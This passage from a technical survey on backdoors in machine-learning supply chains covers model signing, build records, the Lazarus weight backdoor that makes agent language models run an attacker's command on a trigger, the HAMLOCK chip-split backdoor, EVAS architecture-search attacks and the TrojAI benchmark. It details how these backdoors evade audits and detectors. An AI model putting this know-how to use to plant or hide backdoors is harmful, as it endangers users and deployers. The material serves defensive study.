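| Quantisation | Precision of the weights; extra operators that convert between number formats | All other operators; each weight, apart from rounding | Each weight with its rounded version, or two runs of the tool |
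| Export | File format and names; operators used only in training disappear | The weights, and the function the graph computes | Two exports, or the graphs before and after |
| Compilation | Operators merge, move and become machine code | The function, apart from rounding | Two builds, or the outputs of the compiled and uncompiled models |
| Loading | Nothing | The compiled file | The loaded file with the signed one |

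Fine-tuning is the easiest step to check for an architectural backdoor, because even one extra operator is suspicious. But some fine-tuning methods add small trainable matrices beside the existing ones, so the owner has to know which additions to expect. A new weight backdoor is harder to find at this step, because every trained weight has changed.

If the quantisation tool rounds each weight w to the nearest level q, and the scale is s, then

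$$|w - sq| \le \frac{s}{2}$$

With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.237 becomes level 24, which converts back to 0.24. The error is 0.003, within the limit of 0.005. A level of 90 in that place would mean that somebody had changed the weight. Some methods choose a level other than the nearest to reduce the model's overall error, so for those the owner has to rerun the tool and compare the results. Neither check finds a backdoor that correct rounding activates, such as the INT8 attack of Wang and colleagues.

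### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

If the owner records the digest of the audited model, a later comparison will reveal any subsequent change to the file, including an operator that an attacker has added to an exported graph, but not a backdoor that was already there. As *Caleta* (2026) points out, the comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected digest. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the digest posted beside it.

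A digital signature solves that problem, because the attacker would need the publisher's private key to sign a new digest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing models in any format, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented the standard.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this kind of signing, in which software computes a digest of every file in the model's repository and the publisher signs a manifest of the digests. The manifest covers the graph and any accompanying code as well as the weights, so checking files against it can detect changes that a checksum of the weights alone would miss.

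The user still needs to know whose key made the signature. OMS accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create under any name. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the signing service Sigstore instead binds short-lived keys to people's existing accounts and records the signatures in a log. Publishers who watch the log can notice if someone else signs in their name.

A valid signature shows which key holder released a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the file is harmless. The driver who wrote the backdoored plate reader could give it a genuine signature. Criminals can also obtain signatures under false identities. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Disrupts Malware-Signing Service Used by Ransomware Gangs* that an operation called Fox Tempest abused Microsoft's Azure Artifact Signing to create fraudulent certificates, which made malware look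 like trusted software.

### Signed build records

The publisher's signature stops matching once the owner fine-tunes the model. Signed build records extend the protection to later steps by linking each step's input file to its output file. in-toto is a framework for signed statements about each step, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what a build record should contain. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), this includes the output, the builder, the parameters and the dependencies.

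For the plate reader, the record of the export step would contain the digests of the fine-tuned model and the resulting ONNX file, along with the version of the export tool. The record of the compilation step should list the same ONNX digest as its input. If an attacker edits the file between the two steps, the digests won't match and verification will fail.

The chain of records stays intact if the compiler itself adds the backdoor, as in ImpNet, because the records correctly show which compiler and input file produced the output file. If somebody later discovers that the compiler is malicious, developers can use the records to find every model that needs rebuilding. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that the record formats in-toto and SLSA assume deterministic steps with a single parent, whereas developers sometimes merge several models into one or train one model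 on another's outputs.

### Rebuilding a file to check it

A build is reproducible if the same inputs always produce the same file, bit for bit. Two people can then build the file separately and compare digests. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at an industry meeting in September 2025 suggested running builds in parallel, since a difference between the digests could reveal interference with one of the build machines.

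Training is hard to verify by rerunning it, because small rounding differences between runs grow over millions of steps. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* concludes that a mismatch between two training runs therefore proves nothing, and that no independent party can check a model by training it again. This conclusion is fair for large models trained on many chips, but too broad for small ones. The ResNet18 models of Langford and colleagues finished with identical weights, so their training must have been repeatable.

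The owner doesn't need to repeat the training to find an architectural backdoor, because comparing the graphs before and after is enough.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* proposes splitting the pipeline so that people check deterministic steps by hash and rely on signed statements only for training. It names quantisation and serialisation (writing the model to a file) as steps that can be checked this way. Export should therefore be reproducible if two builders use the same versions of everything and the exporter doesn't write the date or random names into the file.

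Compilation is harder to reproduce because some compilers time several versions of each operator on the chip and keep the fastest, so small variations in timing can lead to different machine code in two untampered builds. The owner can save the compiler's choices from the first build and reuse them in the second. The second builder also needs the same compiler version, drivers and libraries.

A matching rebuild rules out interference with one build machine, but not a malicious compiler that both machines use. Both builds would contain the same backdoor, so their digests would match. Detecting it requires Wheeler's test of the compiler. A rebuild also can't detect an attack like DcL-BD, where an uncompromised compiler activates a backdoor through rounding.

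### Who signs models now

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. OpenSSF says it has also integrated the standard into Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, where a prototype signs models automatically during upload.

Automatic signing protects a model only from upload onward. If somebody alters the file between training and upload, the hub signs the altered version. OpenSSF acknowledges that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches the one its developers meant to train. Google's Mihai Maruseac recommends signing a model when training ends and verifying it at every use.

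A 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, cited in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, found that records of origin on Hugging Face were widely incomplete and rarely carried a cryptographic signature. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) that Microsoft is working on signatures and automatic analysis of weights for Foundry, its platform for AI models.

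### Lazarus and the need for an original copy

The strongest recent argument for keeping an original copy comes from *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026), which describes Lazarus, a weight backdoor that needs changes to fewer than ten neurons. The attacker can edit a model's stored weights before somebody deploys it as an agent, a system that runs commands on a user's computer. The attacker could be an employee with access to the storage, and could make the edit after the model has passed every test.

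Language models contain many dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on ordinary text. Lazarus changes a few of them in the model's last feed-forward layer so that they respond to a trigger. Each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. The trigger can be as ordinary as a date. The command can be short because it only has to download and run a longer program.

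On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. With only 23 examples used to set the new weights, the attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of triggered inputs, and the command never appeared on inputs without the trigger. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter, and the attack succeeded 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393.

These rates come from recorded sessions. The researchers supplied the earlier tokens of the command and checked whether the model predicted the next one, which is easier than producing the whole command in a live session. They also used a short, harmless command that prints a message. When they used a longer command and the exact formats that three agent programs require, success on Qwen ranged from 26% to 75%.

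Ordinary tests would probably miss the change. The unaltered Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and each of two altered versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Looking for Lazarus without the original

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether a defender could find the edits without an original copy. They collected 114 altered models and 103 unaltered ones, and had two language models examine them individually, with up to two hours per examination.

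| Auditor and models examined | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 114 altered | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 103 unaltered | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 114 altered | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 103 unaltered | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were nearly always right when they reported a backdoor, but clean verdicts were much less reliable. GPT-6 Astra never judged a model clean, and 47 of the 143 models that Claude Opus 5.5 judged clean had a backdoor.

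The researchers also built a simpler detector from measurements of the weights. Each neuron n in the layer has three lists of weights. Two of them, g and u, determine how strongly the neuron responds, and the third, d, determines what it adds to the model's output. One of the measurements combines their lengths:

$$S_n = \log \lVert g_n \rVert + \log \lVert u_n \rVert + \log \lVert d_n \rVert$$

An altered neuron's score can be much higher or lower than the others in its layer, but unaltered models also contain such outliers. A detector that used only this difference in scores identified 29 of the 35 altered models in the test set and wrongly flagged 14 of the 31 clean ones. A detector that combined it with four other measurements identified 32 altered models and wrongly flagged three clean ones.

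With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could reasonably lie anywhere between 2% and 26%. All 114 altered models also came from three original models and the same attack, so the detector was tested on models closely related to those it trained on, which makes its task easier. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam raises the related concern that a scanner that catches experimental edits may not catch an attacker who has designed around it.

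Even if these rates are accurate, they would not suit a model hub. If ten of 10,000 uploads were altered, the detector would flag about nine of them and about 970 unaltered uploads.

### Comparing with the original

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, draws the same conclusion in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. He says that AI agents can spot such edits, but that detecting them reliably requires comparing the weights with the originals.

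If the two copies should be identical, comparing their digests is enough to detect the attack. Seven altered neurons with three lists of 4,096 weights each, a usual size for a model like Nemotron, contain about 86,000 of the model's 8 billion weights, but changing even one weight would change the digest. The digest wouldn't show where the change was, so a defender who wants to investigate also needs the full original.

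After fine-tuning, the digests differ anyway and the defender has to judge whether the changes look normal. Microsoft's researchers observe that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas a backdoor like Lazarus changes a few lists of weights by a large amount. A simple way to measure this is the relative change in each neuron's weights:

$$r_n = \frac{\lVert w'_n - w_n \rVert}{\lVert w_n \rVert}$$

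Here w is the original list of weights and w′ is the new one. If fine-tuning changed most neurons by 1% or 2% and seven by more than 100%, those seven would be worth inspecting. This comparison gives less certainty than a digest does. The detection rates that Zeng and colleagues report are for checks made without the original weights, and an attacker might hide the edits by making them smaller or by also changing many other weights.

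A defender who compares weights or graphs needs a clean original, because the comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that the original also contains.

### The cost of checking at every load

A model can change in storage at any time, so it makes sense to check its digest whenever a service loads it. To support checking before every use, *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the case of a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's internal models.

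Hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the same speed, a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take about nine and a half minutes, assuming GPT2-XL's weights were stored at 32 bits each and took up 6.4 gigabytes. That delay is acceptable once a day, but not for a service that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises.

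The delay arises because a standard hash function processes a file's blocks in order, each depending on the result for the previous one. Sentry divides the model into blocks and hashes them at the same time on a graphics chip. It can then combine the results in pairs, using a Merkle tree, until a single digest is left. Gan and Ghodsi report speeds up to 269 times those of an ordinary processor.

Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer. When the owner of the plate reader fine-tunes only the last few layers, the digests of the earlier layers should stay the same. Sentry checks the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory, so an attacker can't swap the file between the check and the loading. But the service needs a separate digest for the graph or the compiled program, because extra operators wouldn't change a digest of the weights.

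Hashing is fast compared with the other checks. An audit by a language model can take two hours, so it is better suited to new models than to every restart. Graph comparisons are needed only when a step produces a new file.

### Whether signing only moves the trust

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* argues that SLSA and in-toto still require trust, but in whoever signs the records rather than in the model. An attacker who takes over a training cluster can produce a poisoned model with a complete set of valid records.

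The objection is correct, but moving trust can still help if the new place is easier to defend. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that signs its own records and doesn't let users run their own code, because anyone who could do so might falsify the records. This makes the platform less flexible, since users can't train with custom scripts or new frameworks until its operators have vetted and added them.

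Independent builders offer another partial answer, but it is weaker when they have software in common. If an attacker had a 1% chance of compromising each of two builders, the chance of compromising both would be one in 10,000 only if the builders had nothing in common, and in practice they share a great deal. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* found that a representative set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems depends on 11,508 software packages. If both builders install the same malicious package, their results may match and both may be wrong.

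Attackers do target this software. In early 2026, according to an opinion article in Business Today, they compromised a dependency in the automated build system of LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to language models, and published a malicious release. It stole cloud service passwords, server login keys, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. The release did not put a backdoor in any model, but stolen keys of this kind could let an attacker replace a stored model or sign a false build record.

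### HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between model and chip

All these checks cover only software. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that works only when an altered model runs on an altered chip. The attacker designs or manufactures custom chips for devices such as cameras and cars. General-purpose processors and graphics chips are outside the attack's scope.

The attacker changes one to three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger is present. These values don't affect the model's answer by themselves. A small circuit on the chip detects them, and a second circuit then raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

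The first circuit can be tiny because it needs to read only a number's sign or approximate size. A 32-bit floating-point number stores its sign in one bit, its approximate size in eight and its digits in the other 23.

In tests on image classifiers and four standard datasets, HAMLOCK's altered models assigned at most 0.6% of triggered images to the attacker's class when run in software alone. With the altered chip, the single-neuron version succeeded 100% of the time and the three-neuron version 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

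Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found no backdoor in the software models. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that changes the model's answer, and no trigger does so in software. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time after fine-tuning, even when the defender trained on triggered images with correct labels, because the software model already classified those images correctly.

The evidence about the chip is weaker. Amgain and colleagues call the added circuits "undetectable" in their abstract, but they did not try to detect them. They estimated the circuits' size and power use with chip-design software, without making a chip, and argued that the differences would be too small to distinguish from normal manufacturing variation. For the single-neuron version, the circuits added at most 0.08% to the chip's area and 1.14% to its power use. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network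 backdoor that hides in plain sight* puts the extra power at a few percent for the three-neuron version on one of the chips.

### What hardware attestation could add

With hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in private key to sign a report of the software it has loaded. The owner of the plate reader could compare the digest in the camera's report with the digest of the model they approved.

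This would help if the owner supplied a clean model and the manufacturer changed it. Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the weights back from a finished device, so an accurate report would give the owner information they couldn't otherwise get. The attack also relies on changing the weights unnoticed. When the researchers tried the method on a model with an ordinary backdoor from poisoned data, no single neuron clearly separated triggered images from clean ones, so a small circuit had no reliable signal to detect. If the manufacturer can't alter the weights unnoticed, it has to build a larger detector into the chip, which is easier to find.

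Attestation wouldn't help if the owner had downloaded a model with the altered neurons already in it, because the digest would match. It also reports only the software a chip has loaded, not the chip's circuits. A manufacturer willing to add malicious circuits could build a chip that signs false reports, so the signing component would have to come from someone else.

Swarup Bhunia, one of the HAMLOCK researchers, told Help Net Security that an effective defence could combine inspecting the finished silicon with monitoring the model while it runs. Checking a compiled model against a chip's layout remains an open research problem.

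Rechecking saved requests with the uncompiled model, which defends against compiler backdoors, could also reveal HAMLOCK, because the software model's answers stay correct. Amgain and colleagues did not test this, and the speed of detection would depend on how many photographs the owner rechecked. If the driver with the sticker passed twice a day and the owner rechecked a random 1% of all photographs, the first disagreement would take 50 days on average to appear. Rechecking every photograph overnight would reveal the backdoor within a day of the first attack.

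## Backdoors introduced by automated architecture search

An architecture chosen by neural architecture search (NAS) usually has no clean original to compare it with. If someone tampered with the search, even the first version of the model may be unsafe.

### How a search works

The search space is the set of candidate structures. The score estimates how good a structure is, usually by predicting its accuracy. The search procedure determines which structure to score next.

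NATS-Bench, a standard test bed for search methods, has a small search space. Its models repeat one block, called a cell, which has four points joined by six connections. Each connection holds one of five options: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, an average over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, a skip connection that passes data on unchanged, or nothing. This gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible cells.

Childress and colleagues list three ways to tamper with a search. An attacker could change the score, add a malicious block to the search space, or make the software insert a hidden shortcut into every candidate. The last two insert a branch, which a defender can look for and remove like any other. The survey cites research by Ren Pang's group for all three, but the group's attack changes only the score.

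### A score that measures vulnerability

*The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called EVAS, short for "exploitable and vulnerable arch search". The attacker publishes an architecture, and the victim trains it on clean data. The researchers argue that this is realistic because searching takes a lot of computation, so people use architectures that others have found.

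In EVAS, the attacker trains a second network, the trigger generator, to make a different trigger for each image. The attacker wants an architecture that classifies clean images correctly but assigns triggered images to the class the attacker chose.

Testing every candidate directly would mean training both the model and a generator for it. EVAS instead estimates how easily a generator could learn to fool the candidate while the candidate still has random weights. The estimate uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training changes a network's output:

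$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[J J^{\top}\right], \qquad J = \frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

Here f is the candidate with random weights θ, g is the generator with parameters ϑ, and J measures how small changes to the generator affect the candidate's output. The eigenvalues λ of Θ show how quickly the generator learns different parts of its task. If the largest eigenvalue is 10 and the smallest is 5, κ is 2 and the generator learns all parts at similar speeds. If the smallest is 0.1 instead, κ is 100 and some parts take about 100 times as long as others. A low κ therefore suggests a structure that is easy to attack.

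The score does not include accuracy. Among 900 random structures, κ had little relation to accuracy, and most of the structures were 80% to 95% accurate.

The search starts with 50 random cells. At each step it samples ten, copies the one with the lowest score, changes one operator at random, and replaces the oldest cell in the pool with the result. After 4,000 steps it has scored at most 4,050 cells, about a quarter of the search space, without training any of them.

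The score is only a rough guide to the attack success rate. Pang and colleagues also measured 24 neighbours of the chosen cell, which differ from it in one or two operators. The chosen cell had a score of 3.48 and a success rate of 81.51%. The neighbour with the next-lowest score, 3.68, had a success rate of only 46.76%, which was lower than the rates of three neighbours with scores above 19.

### What the attack achieved

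The researchers compared the chosen cell with ResNet18 and two random cells from the same search space. On CIFAR-10, they first attacked the model the generator was trained against. They then kept the generator fixed and fine-tuned the model or retrained it from scratch.

| Structure | Clean accuracy | Attack success | After fine-tuning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS | 94.26% | 81.51% | 74.40% | 64.57% |
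| ResNet18 | 96.10% | 59.73% | 53.87% | 31.15% |
| Random cell 1 | 91.91% | 53.21% | 45.81% | 39.72% |
| Random cell 2 | 92.05% | 47.04% | 45.16% | 45.02% |

The generator fooled even an unmodified ResNet18 model 59.73% of the time, so EVAS worsens an existing weakness, by about 22 percentage points in this test. By contrast, the logic gates of Langford and colleagues add a new function that works 100% of the time and that retraining cannot weaken.

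The gap was smaller on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attack succeeded 60.97% of the time against the EVAS structure and 53.53% against ResNet18. After retraining, the rates were 49.47% and 44.39%. On ImageNet16, a set of 16 × 16 pixel images in 120 classes, the rates before retraining were 55.83% and 42.28%.

A gap of five points may be noise. In an appendix, Pang and colleagues tried all 32 ways of placing 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 convolutions on five of the cell's connections. The chosen cell must be one of the 32, but none of them matches its success rate of 81.51%. Only one matches its clean accuracy of 94.26%, and that one has a success rate of 87.05%. If this is the same cell, two measurements of its success rate differ by more than five points.

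A careful user might also reject the EVAS structure because ResNet18 was more accurate on all three datasets, by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 6.6 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet16.

The driver in the plate-reader example could not easily use this attack, because the generator needs the photograph before it can make the trigger. EVAS is better suited to an attacker who submits image files. The attacker also needs data similar to the victim's, and in these tests both used the same dataset.

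Poisoning makes the attack much stronger. When 0.01% of the fine-tuning images contained triggers, the success rate rose to about 100% with no loss of accuracy. In a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, 0.01% is five images out of 50,000. But the paper reports this result only for the EVAS structure, so it is unclear how much the structure contributed.

### Why there may be nothing to excise

The chosen cell has a skip connection from point 0 to point 3 and convolutions on the other five connections. All are standard operators. No separate part of the graph detects a trigger, so a reviewer cannot find the backdoor by looking for a nonstandard operator, and a defender cannot remove it by deleting a branch.

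Pang and colleagues suggest that certain combinations of convolutions form "shortcuts" that recognise triggers, but they did not locate one and left the cause for later research. Childress and colleagues describe the result as a dormant subgraph that responds to a specific trigger pattern, but Pang and colleagues identified no such subgraph, and their triggers differ from image to image.

Small changes to the architecture reduce the vulnerability, even though it has no clear location. Replacing the skip connection with a 1 × 1 convolution lowered the attack success rate from 81.51% to 51.19%, below the rate for ResNet18, and clean accuracy fell by only one point. None of the 24 neighbouring architectures had a success rate above 62.35%. A defender could therefore change an operator or two and retrain without knowing how the weakness works. The researchers made these measurements to study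 their search, and did not propose or test the change as a defence.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues had already tried to find backdoors by search, using a fixed trigger. They modified DARTS, a gradient-based search method, to favour architectures that performed worse on triggered images. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the effect was too small to change the predictions meaningfully. Fine-tuning removed it within a few epochs, except when the trigger used impossible values such as negative pixels. The researchers believe that DARTS cannot build the complex connections a backdoor needs.

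The two experiments suggest that searching among ordinary operators can find structures that are unusually easy to fool, but is less likely to produce a reliable detector for a fixed trigger. A larger search space might make such a detector more likely.

### Defences tried against EVAS

Pang and colleagues tested three defences, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly scores between 0.62 and 0.90, well below its detection threshold of 2. STRIP, which blends each incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable, did no better than guessing.

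Tests in another appendix show that both defences also missed the attack on ResNet18 and the two random cells, so the structure does not explain these failures. Pang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the image-specific triggers. The 2022 preprint, *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, reports the failures without this comparison, which makes the structure look harder to detect than it is.

The third defence, Fine-Pruning, removes rarely used neurons and then fine-tunes the model. It reduced attack success on the EVAS structure from 81.51% to 72.56% on CIFAR-10, and from 55.83% to 32.57% on ImageNet16. The paper says Fine-Pruning affected EVAS less than ResNet18, but this is true only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell by about nine points for both, and on ImageNet16 it fell by 23 points for EVAS and 15 for ResNet18.

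### Whether honest searches produce weaker models

In an earlier study from the same group, *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) tested whether architecture search weakens models even without tampering. They compared models from ten search methods with seven designed by people, using five kinds of attack: small changes to inputs, mislabelled training data, backdoors, copying a model through its answers, and working out which examples it had trained on.

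The models found by architecture search were generally more vulnerable than the human-designed ones. In one test with small input changes, more than 300 of 1,000 images fooled seven searched models, while fewer than ten fooled seven of the human designs. On CIFAR-10, the TrojanNN backdoor attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against most searched models and reduced clean accuracy by less than three percentage points.

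The researchers think searched models are more vulnerable because search methods save time by judging candidates early in training, which favours structures that learn quickly. Such structures have smooth, consistent gradients, and many attacks also follow gradients. The searched cells also tended to be wide and shallow, with many skip connections. Models chosen at random from the same search space were less vulnerable to several of the attacks, which suggests that the selection is responsible rather than the building blocks.

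The researchers then made the DARTS cell deeper and replaced its skip connections. This lowered TrojanNN's success rate from 99.9% to 84.2%, but made the model more sensitive to mislabelled training data.

According to the 2021 paper, Devaguptapu and colleagues independently found that searched models were more vulnerable to small input changes. Some of the group's later results fit the explanation less well. An appendix to the EVAS paper reports almost no relation between how easily a structure trains and how vulnerable it is to the trigger generator (a Kendall correlation of 0.100, where 0 means none). The correlation between accuracy and vulnerability was −0.390, so in about 70% of pairs the more accurate structure was less vulnerable. A benign search for accuracy in this space would therefore tend to avoid the weakness that EVAS looks for. These results are a reason not to assume that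 every searched model is weak, though they do not refute the 2021 study, which used other attacks and a different search space.

### Four possible safeguards

A defender could audit the search space before the search begins. This should work against a malicious block, because the defender can inspect each building block once instead of every finished model. It would not stop EVAS, whose five operators are all harmless by themselves. Pang and colleagues did not test an audit, but their measurement suggests that a better check would be to train a trigger generator against the finished model and compare the generator's success rate with its rate against a familiar structure such as ResNet18.

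A signed log could record every candidate and its score. A reviewer could then recompute some of the scores and notice if the search had favoured something other than accuracy. The signed build records described earlier could include this information, but none of the studies discussed here built or tested such a log for architecture search. A signature would not prove that the log was complete, and an EVAS attacker who publishes only a structure does not have to supply a log.

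Rerunning the search could reveal missing or false entries in its log. The defender would need the same random choices, and small rounding differences could still make the second search diverge. The defender would also have to check the score, because rerunning a malicious search reproduces its result. Even if the score is legitimate, an attacker could run the search 100 times with different random choices and publish the most vulnerable winner with a genuine, reproducible log. Pang and colleagues tested neither this attack nor rerunning as a defence.

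The simplest safeguard is to discard the structure and train a different one that the defender trusts. This removes both an inserted branch and the weakness that EVAS selects for. The ResNet18 results are partial evidence that this works, since the attack succeeded 31.15% of the time on a retrained ResNet18, compared with 64.57% on the retrained EVAS structure. However, the generator used on ResNet18 had been trained against ResNet18. Pang and colleagues do not report how well a generator made for the EVAS structure works against a different one, which is the situation the defender would create. The defender also loses any advantage the searched structure had, such as speed on a particular chip.

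### How far the threat applies today

The evidence for EVAS comes from image classifiers with inputs of at most 32 × 32 pixels and a search space of 15,625 cells. It is unknown whether the same score would find weak structures among large language models. Developers who reuse a published design don't run a search, so this attack affects them only if the design came from a compromised search.

A commercial AutoML provider that controls the search space, the score and the search procedure could tamper with any of them, and the customer might see only the finished model. The 2021 paper names products from Microsoft, Google and IBM as examples of AutoML, but neither it nor the EVAS paper reports an attack on one.

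Some developers may now ask a language-model agent to propose an architecture instead of running a search procedure. None of the studies discussed here tested whether an attacker could influence such an agent to choose a vulnerable architecture. The agent could also write new operators, so there would be no fixed list of building blocks to audit, and an inserted backdoor would be possible as well as an EVAS-style weakness. Ring and Divyanshu showed that ChatGPT can write a backdoor into a model definition when asked, but this does not show what it would propose to an honest developer.

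## What backdoor benchmarks test and what they leave out

Pang and colleagues tested EVAS on their own models, against defences they chose. Most researchers in this field do the same, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark gives every defender the same set of models. The organisers put backdoors in some of them and don't tell the defenders which ones.

Abbasi and colleagues list four tasks a defender may face: detecting a backdoor, locating it, repairing the model, and proving that a restricted family of triggers cannot work. For detection, the defender's program usually gives each model a score from 0 (clean) to 1 (backdoored). Setting a threshold on this score then gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

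ROC-AUC, a common summary that needs no threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### TrojAI

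TrojAI is the largest public effort of this kind. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 28 rounds, starting with a trial round and ending with one in December 2024. They cover image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and agents that learn by trial and error. For example, one agent normally crosses a grid to reach a green square, but walks into lava when it sees the trigger.

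*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that NIST divided each round's models into three sets. NIST published the training set and kept the test set on its own servers, where teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. It used the third set, the holdout, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. NIST concluded that they had not done so in the first round, since several teams also met the target on the holdout (*TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, 2020).

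The choice of score affected which detectors ranked highest in TrojAI. TrojAI first ranked teams by cross entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that rates a clean model 0.92 loses about 2.5 points, one that rates it 0.999 loses 6.9, and the penalty has no upper limit. Teams learned to improve their scores by adjusting the probabilities they reported instead of finding more backdoors. In Round 12, the detector with the best cross entropy output only 0 or 0.92. Another submission had a worse cross entropy but was better at telling backdoored models from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.958. TrojAI later made AUC its main score.

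An average over many attacks can also hide a detector's weakness against some of them. While preparing a round on models that detect malicious Android apps, the organisers tested existing backdoor detectors. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method for choosing triggers.

The labels can also be wrong. NIST found that a software bug had left four first-round models labeled as poisoned without a trigger, so a detector that correctly called them clean would have lost points.

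### Scoring a repair

Near the end of the programme, TrojAI added rounds on removing backdoors. It scored them by "fidelity":

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy from 80% to 76%, the fidelity is 0.947 × 0.95, or 0.90. For language models, the accuracy term uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

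Multiplying the two terms prevents a team from winning by wrecking the model. In a saved copy of the leaderboard for the language-model round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and an average MMLU score of 58%. Another entry had a fidelity of 0.30, and its repaired models averaged 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved.

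For an architectural backdoor, fidelity would also have to measure whether the malicious operators are gone. A repair that retrained the layers after a malicious branch might stop the attack and score close to 1, but the branch would still be in the graph, and later training could reactivate it.

### What was in Round 15

NIST's records show that Childress and colleagues are wrong when they write in their survey that TrojAI's Round 15 was the first public benchmark to distribute ONNX files with hidden branches. In a table in the same survey, they describe TrojAI's coverage of structural backdoors as "Minimal; no compiler path".

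Round 15 in NIST's list is a question-answering round from August 2023, if the trial round is counted as Round 0. This numbering matches another entry in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, which labels an object-detection set from February 2023 as Round 13. The survey dates Round 15 to 2024, but Majurski (2023) announced its opening on 23 August 2023 in *nlp-question-answering-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*.

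The models in this round answer questions about English text. The entry in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) describes some of them as "poisoned with a known trigger" and mentions neither ONNX nor altered structures. The survey could not have meant a different round either, because Reese and colleagues state that the whole programme focused on backdoors in the weights and deliberately excluded architectural ones.

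Their reason is that a buyer can inspect the structure of a purchased model. Most models use well-known designs, so the supplier would have to justify any deviation. They call checking the network definition "relatively straightforward". This is a fair argument when the buyer has both the graph and a trusted reference, because software can then compare the two. It is much weaker when a person has to read the code, as the two user studies above showed. The argument also doesn't cover a compiler that changes the graph after the inspection, or a structure that comes from an automated search and has no reference.

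### Coverage of the main suites

Three other suites show a similar pattern. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for language models, covers poisoned data, poisoned weights, attacks that steer a model's hidden states, and attacks on its step-by-step reasoning, according to Reese and colleagues. The steering attacks resemble HiddenLayer's refusal backdoor, but the list does not include steering hidden in a model's computational graph.

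According to Childress and colleagues, BackdoorBench is a suite for data and weight backdoors with "a few gating ops" (operators that switch a signal on or off), and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS competition, has no structural backdoors.

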